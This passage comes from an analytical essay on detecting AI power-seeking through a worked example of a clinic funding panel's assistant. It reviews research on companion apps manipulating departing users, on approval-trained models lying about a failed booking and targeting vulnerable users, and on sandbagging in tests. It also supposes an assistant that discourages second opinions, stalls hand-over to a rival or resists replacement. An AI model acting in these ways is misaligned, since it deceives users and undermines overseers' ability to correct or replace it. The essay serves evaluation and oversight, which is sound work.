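Most of the measures described so far would also rise if the clinic panel's assistant were simply good at its job. It would write convincing briefs, and the panel would come to rely on it. Members would stop checking advice that is nearly always right, and nobody would keep a substitute ready. An evaluator who finds persuasion, dependence and trust may therefore be looking at a useful tool that isn't seeking power.

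The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on AI adoption don't distinguish between uses that empower people and uses that disempower them. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, they haven't necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many people will see only how much valuable work the AI is doing.

### Losing a skill without losing power

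Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about skills. They don't consider someone less empowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars after gaining access to GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. A panel member who can no longer add up a clinic's budget by hand has probably lost nothing that matters, but if she can no longer tell whether a maternity unit is safe, she has lost a skill she needs to judge the assistant's advice.

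The GPS argument is hard to answer in everyday cases. *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, from The Third Hemisphere, describes a friend asking its author what is wrong with using Google Maps instead of a paper map. The author had a strong intuition but no strong answer.

People who depend on a system may lose nothing from day to day and still be badly exposed if it fails. An editor's note on Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* (2019) describes Brad Parkinson, the original chief architect of GPS, as a strong advocate of adding other sources of navigation and timing, such as the radio system eLoran, because so many essential technologies depend on GPS. GPS is a clear case of heavy dependence on a system that has no goals and so does not seek power.

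The forum post suggests several ways to find out whether a particular use empowers people. Researchers could interview users, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or test whether they notice deliberately planted errors. A commenter adds that these error tests mostly catch the failures that evaluators expect and miss institutional ones, such as staff staying silent for fear of liability. The post also suggests checking how well people can predict what a system will do. For example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks from whatever an image generator produces.

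To test whether panel members can predict the ranking, the health authority could change one figure in an old application and ask them whether the clinic will move up or down. If they got 16 of 20 right in the first year and 11 of 20 in the second, when guessing would give about 10, they would be following a ranking they no longer understand. That would be a reason to worry about the panel, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had sought the change.

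### How far each observation should raise suspicion

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the assistant seeks power, and then observes that the panel's reliance on it is growing. Growing reliance is 95 percent likely if the assistant seeks power and 90 percent likely if it is benign, because people come to rely on useful tools in either case. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it seeks power is now

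(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.053.

The evaluator's suspicion has barely changed. Suppose the evaluator instead finds that the assistant discourages members from getting a second opinion. This behavior is 30 percent likely from a power-seeking system and 3 percent likely from a benign one.

| Observation | Likelihood if power-seeking | Likelihood if benign | Suspicion afterwards |
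|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance grows | 95% | 90% | 5.3% |
| It discourages second opinions | 30% | 3% | 34% |
| It doesn't discourage them | 70% | 97% | 3.7% |

These likelihoods are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio and the starting suspicion. The ratio is about 1.06 for growing reliance and 10 for discouraging second opinions. The assistant's conduct is therefore better evidence of power-seeking than its measured power, which shows how exposed the panel is.

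Passing the test is only mildly reassuring, because most power-seeking systems in this example would pass it too. Failing two such tests would raise the probability that a system seeks power to 84 percent if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a single cause, such as how the developer trained the system, could produce both failures.

### Conduct worth testing

The most informative conduct gives a system more power without making it more useful. Four examples apply to the panel:

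- Reliance rises without accuracy. Suppose the panel accepts 70 percent of recommendations one year and 90 percent the next. If the assistant's accuracy on a fixed set of old applications rose from 75 to 92 percent, the improvement could explain the change. If accuracy stayed at 75 percent, something else must.
- The assistant obstructs substitutes. An evaluator could ask it to compare its own brief with a rival's, then swap the names on the two briefs and ask again. An assistant that prefers whichever brief carries its own name is not judging quality.
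- The assistant discourages outside advice. A member could mention that she plans to ask a retired doctor about a maternity clinic. The adviser has to be a good one, because warning her against a clinic's lobbyist would be sensible.
- The assistant holds on to users who try to leave. The chair could ask it to hand its scoring notes to a new supplier, and the evaluator could check whether it stalls or leaves something out.

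Reliance that rises without a rise in accuracy is the weakest evidence of the four, because it can happen without the system doing anything to cause it, for example if the members are busier. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a longitudinal study in which people at first preferred humans to AI for emotional support, but shifted meaningfully towards AI after a month of routine conversations with a general-purpose AI system that nobody had prompted to offer such support.

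Reliance can rise while people's judgement gets worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either readily endorsed what they had done or did not. Those who used the flattering model considered themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

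Discouraging outside advice is hard to score because a reply can encourage outside help while also presenting the chatbot as the user's source of support. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which concerns users with suicidal thoughts who have refused to contact anyone else, codes these two behaviors separately. If a chatbot recommended that the user talk to someone else but offered to fill that role for now, an evaluator who recorded only the recommendation would miss the offer.

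### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether companion apps try to keep users from leaving. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 percent of real conversations across three datasets.

For the main audit, GPT-4o played a user of six popular companion apps, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells per app, and two people independently classified them. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies, in 37.4 percent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something the user would miss. Others claimed that the companion would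 suffer, or described it grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and operates as a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies, so companion apps evidently don't have to manipulate users who say goodbye.

The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether the replies keep people talking. In it, 1,161 adults talked with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral reply, they stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion replied that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one. The extra engagement seemed to come from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

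User complaints probably wouldn't reveal the most effective of these tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and described how they would react. The needy and coercive replies made readers more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The promise of one more thing had no detectable effect on either.

The audit is good evidence that some apps try to prolong conversations, but it shows little about why. The most common category of reply made users feel that they were leaving too soon. People also do this to their guests, and the researchers had no human replies for comparison. Keeping someone in a conversation for an extra 80 seconds is also a much weaker form of influence than controlling their decisions.

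### Benchmarks of manipulation and dependence

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models, now old, for six manipulative patterns. The most relevant are user retention, which here means fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and brand bias, which means favouring the developer's own products. In replies to the prompts testing for each pattern, user retention appeared 77 percent of the time and brand bias 29 percent. Rates of user retention ranged from 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 percent for Llama 3 70B.

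Three of the tested models also served as judges. The Gemini judge rated other Gemini models more leniently on brand bias than the OpenAI and Anthropic judges did. An evaluator who uses AI to look for self-favouring behaviour should therefore use judges from several companies.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures six behaviours expected to support people's control over their own lives, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. The researchers ran 500 simulated requests for each behaviour on 25 models. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. Average scores ranged from 24 percent for asking clarifying questions to 42 percent for avoiding value manipulation.

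Scores varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8 percent. Scores also changed abruptly between model generations. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on maintaining social boundaries, which includes declining to become a user's partner or financial adviser, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Evaluators therefore have to repeat such tests after every major update.

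To check the automated scores, 468 people rated 900 of the replies. The AI judge agreed moderately with their average rating (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but individual people agreed less with the average of the other raters (0.32). People may disagree about which behaviour supports someone's agency.

A model may also score low only because it did what the user asked. In the tests on important decisions, the simulated user asked the model to decide and gave reasons why it should, such as stress. The conduct of the companion apps in the study by De Freitas and colleagues is more suspicious because they worked against what the user had just said they wanted.

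More recent models have similar problems. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1 percent of the tests for that. They fostered dependence more often when the simulated user was a teenager. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the AI judge in 83.3 percent of cases.

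All three benchmarks used prompts or simulated users that put some pressure on the models, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They still help with the calculation above because they give some idea of what typical models do under pressure. If most models on the market foster a false sense of friendship when prompted to, seeing the panel's assistant do so reveals little about that assistant. Its behavior is more informative when similar models don't do the same thing, or when nobody prompted it.

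### Manipulation when someone else sets the goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of AI manipulation with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

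The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both AI conditions. In one, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. An AI judge checked the conversations on public policy and found at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of replies in the first condition and 8.8 percent in the second.

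More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that disparaged other people or groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

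The results support measuring conduct and persuasive effect separately. An assistant might try to manipulate the panel and fail, which would be evidence that it seeks power but doesn't have much. Or it might persuade the panel with accurate facts alone, in which case it would have power, but there would be little evidence that it was seeking it.

The researchers gave the model a side to argue for and did not test how it talked with people when it had no goal, so the 8.8 percent figure also doesn't measure what the model does on its own. If the panel's assistant behaved the same way, the evaluator would first need to see its instructions.

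### Training on approval or engagement

A system can also learn to manipulate people without aiming at power. If developers reward a model whenever users approve of its replies or keep talking, training will strengthen whatever behavior produces approval or longer conversations. That may include flattering users, making them feel guilty and discouraging them from going elsewhere.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by training a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

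In another task, users talked about problems such as substance abuse. Even when only 2 percent of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An evaluator using a small panel of users could easily miss this behaviour, because if 2 percent of people are vulnerable, there is an 87 percent chance that a panel of seven includes none of them.

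The users in these experiments were artificial, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. But developers do train on similar signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chat models whose rewards come mainly from a model of people's preferences, but also from models trained on real conversations to predict user behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that people often approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs, so approval is an unreliable guide to users' interests.

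This explanation can change what the evaluator should conclude. Suppose 10 percent of all systems are benign but trained for engagement, and 20 percent of those discourage second opinions. Another 85 percent are benign and have no such training, and 1 percent of those discourage second opinions. The rate across all benign systems is then 3 percent, the figure used earlier. If the assistant discourages second opinions, there is still a 34 percent chance that it seeks power, but it is more likely, at 46 percent, to be benign and trained for engagement.

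If the evaluator also learns that the developer trained the assistant for engagement, the probability that the assistant is seeking power falls to about 7 percent. This assumes that such training is equally common among power-seeking and other systems, and that 30 percent of power-seeking systems discourage second opinions with or without it. The evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the system.

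The panel may suffer the same harm in either case, but the distinction helps predict what the assistant will do next. An evaluator could test situations where approval and power conflict. Suppose a member says she would be delighted if the assistant helped her find an independent expert. A system that has learned to please users should help, whereas one that seeks power has a reason to discourage her. The evaluator could also block one way the assistant holds on to users. A learned habit should then mostly disappear, while a system that seeks power might look for another way.

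Neither test is conclusive. A habit may persist where it earns no approval, and a power-seeking system may help the member because it suspects a test or wants her trust.

### Whose power is it?

"The assistant" could mean the copy running for this panel, with its memory of past rounds. It could also mean every copy of the same model or, loosely, the company that supplies it. Any of these could actually hold the power that an evaluator measures.

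The cases so far differ in whether the developer controlled the power its model gained. When the Pentagon depended on Claude, Anthropic set conditions on how the military could use it. But GPT-4o's users forced OpenAI to bring back a model it had wanted to retire, so their attachment gave the model a kind of power that OpenAI didn't control. In DarkBench, models from the same developer showed similar rates of manipulation. Kran and colleagues suggest that these rates may reflect the developer's values and policies, though models from one company also share training data and methods.

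Power spread across copies is easy to miss when evaluators look at one organisation at a time. Suppose 30 health authorities use the same model and each funds ten clinics. In each authority, the model shifts one award from a rural clinic to an urban one. No single authority would notice, but together the shifts would move 30 of 300 awards from rural to urban clinics. If each copy instead favoured rural or urban clinics at random, most of the shifts would cancel out, leaving a typical net change of about five awards. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by pooling results from many authorities.

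To find out what the panel's reliance attaches to, an evaluator could change one part of the arrangement at a time:

| Change | If the panel's reliance falls sharply, it was mainly on |
|---|---|
| Replace the running copy with a new one that has no memory of past rounds | This copy |
| Put a different model behind the same name and screen | The model |
| Keep the model but have another company supply it under its own name | The company |

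The panel members shouldn't know when the copy or the model changes, or they may react to being told about the change instead of to any difference they notice. Someone should also check that the replacement does the work equally well, since otherwise the panel may rely on it less because it does the work less well.

Working out whether the conduct comes from the supplier or the model requires different evidence, starting with who gains from it. If an assistant recommends its supplier's other products, the supplier's interests are the obvious explanation. Those interests can't easily explain why an assistant would argue against an upgrade its supplier wants to install, or try to preserve its own memory when the supplier plans to delete it. If many copies favour one another over equally good rivals without being instructed to, the conduct probably comes from the model. Messages in which the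 copies agreed on a plan would be much stronger evidence that they were acting together than the favouritism alone.

The evaluator should also ask the supplier for the assistant's instructions and training rewards. Even if these don't mention discouraging second opinions, the supplier may have caused the conduct by accident. The evaluator can test whether the supplier is able to stop it. If the supplier instructs the assistant to support second opinions and it does so in, say, 98 of 100 test conversations, the supplier probably has control over this conduct, whoever caused it. If the assistant keeps discouraging second opinions, the supplier may be profiting from power it can't direct.

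## Keeping a record over time and deciding when to act

One set of tests shows how much power the clinic panel's assistant has at one moment. To find out whether the assistant is gaining power, the health authority has to repeat the same tests and keep the results so it can compare them.

### A register for the clinic panel

The one-page register below uses invented figures. The panel discusses only the top fifteen clinics in the assistant's ranking, so the last row compares those fifteen with a list that an analyst drew up without seeing the ranking.

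| Measure | January | July | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, budget, permissions | Fixed quota, £0, read-only | The same | None |
| Accuracy on 100 old applications | 86% | 87% | +1 point |
| Persuasive effect | 5 points | 14 points | +9 (1 to 17) |
| Replacement time | 1 month | 4 months | +3 months (one drill each) |
| Override rate | 8 of 80 | 2 of 80 | −7.5 points (−15 to 0) |
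| Planted errors caught | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | −30 points (−59 to −1) |
| Clinics shared with the analyst's list | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | −3 (one list each) |

The override rate covers the two funding rounds before each date. The other tests use old applications. For comparison with the last row, two lists of fifteen clinics drawn at random from forty would share about six, and two analysts working separately shared eleven.

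The authority also keeps a short log of events beneath the table. In this example, the supplier installed a new model in March, two experienced members retired in April, and the authority changed its application form in May.

### Reading the rows together

An audit of the assistant's resources would find no change over six months, although every social measure has moved towards more power for the assistant.

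Better advice can't explain the fall in the override rate, because the assistant's accuracy rose only from 86 to 87 percent. That is about 11 wrong recommendations out of 80 in the first period and about 10 in the second. If every override corrected a real mistake, about 3 wrong recommendations took effect in the first period and about 8 in the second.

The intervals are wide, and most of them almost reach zero, so no single row would justify much alarm. Five rows moving in the same direction is stronger evidence, but not five times as strong. A busy spring could have made members easier to persuade, less likely to override and worse at catching errors, all at once. It wouldn't explain why the second supplier now needs four months, or why the assistant's shortlist has drifted away from the analyst's. (The new application form might explain the four months, if the second supplier's software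 can't read it.)

The authority can fairly conclude that the assistant has more power over this panel than it had in January. The register doesn't show that the assistant sought that power. To test the two possible causes in the log, the evaluator could put the old model back for half of the test applications and compare the five remaining members with their own January results. If those five still catch 70 percent of planted errors, the retirements probably explain the fall in that row.

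### Should the rows become one index?

A minister who oversees thirty such panels will want one number for each. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed proposal of this kind in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They want to score the power that technology companies, governments, universities and civil society hold over one another, but they haven't produced any scores yet.

Supporters of a power index make a mostly practical case for it. The Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, drew policymakers' attention beyond economic growth, and they hope a power index would do something similar for AI. An index is also easy to compare across years and to report in a newspaper.

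For each pair of groups, Kim and colleagues would record six things, most of them from Dahl: the resources one group can draw on, the means by which it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, how much it changes the probability of those actions, and what each group loses through the attempt. They warn that these may not be comparable, and they would publish the separate assessments and a written report next to any overall profile. A panel of experts would choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymous questionnaires in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one.

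Agreement among experts would make the choice of weights less personal, but it wouldn't make the weights correct. Suppose an evaluator scores two panels' assistants from 0 to 100 on each form of social power:

| | Persuasion | Dependence | Trusted position | Control over options | Equal weights | Dependence counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 70 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 40 |
| Panel B | 20 | 90 | 20 | 40 | 42.5 | 52 |

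Which assistant gets the higher power score depends on a weight that nobody can derive from the data. The scales are just as arbitrary, since a replacement time of four months scores 33 if the scale ends at one year and 17 if it ends at two.

Averaging also assumes that a low score in one row offsets a high score in another, which is often false for power. An assistant that chooses the shortlist can decide nearly everything, even if it persuades nobody and the authority could replace it tomorrow. If it scored 100 for control over options and 0 in every other row, its average would be 25. A geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, would give it zero.

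The proposal also shows how easily an index can return to counting resources. Kim and colleagues list the reduction of power to resources as a common mistake. But their first assessment of where power is shifting concludes that technology companies are gaining it, based on cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Those are the easiest trends to find figures for. The index would also leave out the power of AI systems, which matters most here, because it deliberately measures only the power of groups of people, so it would not include the hold that GPT-4o had over OpenAI in August 2025.

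Discarding the clinic panel's separate rows would be wasteful. A minister who needs a headline figure could get the worst row for each panel, or the number of rows that have crossed a limit, since someone can trace either one to a measurement and check it.

### When people aim for the numbers

Measures usually become less reliable once people have a reason to improve the results, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the authority, worried by the July figures, tells the panel to override at least 5 percent of recommendations, or four in 80. The members could meet the target by swapping the tenth and eleventh clinics twice, without reading anything more carefully.

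The other rows can also become less reliable over time. Members learn what planted errors look like. A manager can keep a contract with a second supplier and never test it. If the assistant's supplier obtains the analyst's old shortlists and trains on them, the overlap will rise even if the analyst was biased. The assistant might also behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging and suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming the worst result the evidence allows.

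The authority can slow the decay by changing the types of planted error each time, while keeping a few constant for comparison, and by having someone outside the panel hold the answers. It shouldn't tie anyone's pay or contract to a row in the register. If it must set a target, the share of planted errors caught is a better choice than the override rate, because the easiest way to catch more errors is to read the briefs. This holds only if the evaluator also counts sound recommendations the panel rejects.

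### Who holds the data

No single party could fill in the register alone.

- The panel members know whether they read a brief and why they followed it, though they are poor judges of how much it influenced them.
- The authority has the votes and can run drills and planted-error tests.
- The supplier has the conversation logs, the training methods and the dates of model changes. It is also the only party that can compare all its customers.
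- Nobody has the analyst's shortlist, or the members' performance before the assistant arrived, unless someone decides to collect them. The early baseline can't be recovered later.

The supplier's data are the hardest to get, and its interests may conflict with the authority's. The best time to ask is before the authority signs the contract, when it could require notice of every model change, access to its own logs, and permission to run tests with altered applications.

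### Company and legal thresholds

The authority's register covers one panel. Developers and lawmakers have set their own triggers for whole models, which could in principle prompt action long before any panel noticed a problem.

OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but didn't go through them one by one. It said it would deal with the risk through rules against political campaigning with its products and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND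 Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

Persuasion seems to meet the measurability criterion, since randomised trials measure it about as well as anyone measures a dangerous capability. The severity and timing criteria are harder to meet and would exclude most social power. For example, a panel's reliance grows gradually, and the authority could still reverse it at any given moment.

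In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The document describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing models beforehand. This argument has some merit, because social power depends on the people who use a model, but monitoring conversations would still miss agenda control.

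The same document defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its tiers measure only what the model can do, such as evading monitoring, and not whether users could manage without it. They therefore don't count an organisation being too dependent on its assistant to switch it off, though that might seem to fit the definition.

A defined threshold can affect whether a developer pauses training. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework's 2025 text, no persuasion test result would lead to a pause.

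Google does have a level for manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced that September. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google marks the level as exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It has added lower, early levels for some other risks but not for this one. It also treats manipulation as misuse, where someone uses the model to cause harm, so an assistant that came to mislead its panel as a side effect of training wouldn't clearly count. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

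Google recommends only moderate security against theft for models at this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That is a sensible reason for moderate security, but society can defend itself only if somebody notices the harm, and people are less likely to notice slow changes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Its definition covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Those decision-makers could include officials like the panel's members, whereas OpenAI's definition mentions public opinion and democratic processes.

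The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that it was intended. But the person must have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, a condition that is close to Dahl's definition of power and just as hard to prove.

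The Act also addresses trusted positions by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors these people must catch, and the experiments on biased writing aids suggest that a warning may do little. The assistant probably isn't high-risk anyway. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess whether individual people qualify for public services, but the assistant ranks clinics.

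| Text | Persuasion | Dependence | Trusted position | Control over options and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Removed | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 legal document | Listed, no tiers | No | No | Public opinion |
| Google's framework | Exploratory level, for misuse | No | No | Beliefs |
| EU code of practice | Listed | No | No | Beliefs |
| EU AI Act | Banned if manipulative and harmful | No | High-risk systems only | Only if manipulative and harmful |

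None of the five sets a limit on how much an organisation may depend on a system, and none clearly covers an honest shortlist that leaves out the clinics a panel would have preferred. Moon and Boudreaux's minimum for human participation would partly cover trusted positions, but it is only a proposal. The severity thresholds are another obstacle. OpenAI's legal document gives 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm, whereas a model that moved one award of £500,000 in each of thirty authorities would move £15 million in total. For now, an organisation that wants a trigger for social power has to set its own.

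### Setting limits in advance

The authority should choose its limits before it sees the results, because afterwards someone can find a reason why a bad figure doesn't matter. It might decide to act if the panel catches fewer than half of the planted errors or if replacement would take more than two months, and July's figures cross both limits.

With 20 planted errors, a panel that actually catches 70 percent of errors will score below half only about 2 percent of the time. A panel that catches 40 percent will score below half about 75 percent of the time, so the test would miss that decline one time in four. Five independent rows with the same false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm on about 10 percent of dates. The authority could therefore respond to a first crossing with a small step, such as repeating the test or fixing the backup, and save more drastic measures for a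 second crossing.

### Responses and their costs

A second supplier reduces dependence but would do nothing about persuasion or careless checking. With the same monthly loss and yearly risk as before, cutting the replacement time from four months back to one is worth £12,000 a year, only slightly more than the £10,000 that two drills cost.

Scheduled work without AI helps members keep their skills, but doing a whole round by hand would take the panel 105 working days. Doing five applications per member would take about 13. The authority would have to decide whether that time is better spent visiting clinics.

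Independent briefings limit both the assistant's ability to persuade and its control over which options people consider. An analyst could write briefs on the clinics ranked eighth to fifteenth, where the assistant's advice is most likely to change the result, and on two chosen at random from further down the list. These ten briefs might take a week or two. To keep them independent, the analyst must draft them without using the assistant's model.

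The authority could also limit the assistant's role, for example by letting it write briefs but not rank applications, or by showing its ranking only after members have recorded their own choices. These limits act most directly on the assistant's trusted position, but they can also add the most mistakes, because the assistant may judge better than the panel. If the members judged 75 percent of applications correctly on their own, they would make 20 mistakes in 80 applications. Only about 8 wrong recommendations took effect in the second period, so a ban would more than double the number of mistakes.

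The panel now gives less protection than it did in January if the assistant gets worse. If a faulty update cut the assistant's accuracy to 60 percent, it would make 32 mistakes in 80 applications. The January panel, which caught 70 percent of mistakes, would let about 10 through, and the July panel would let about 19 through. The authority could regain much of that protection by having members record their own choice first for a random half of the applications. This would take some extra reading time, but members would still have the assistant's help. The authority should log the change so that it can use the next set of figures to check whether it worked.
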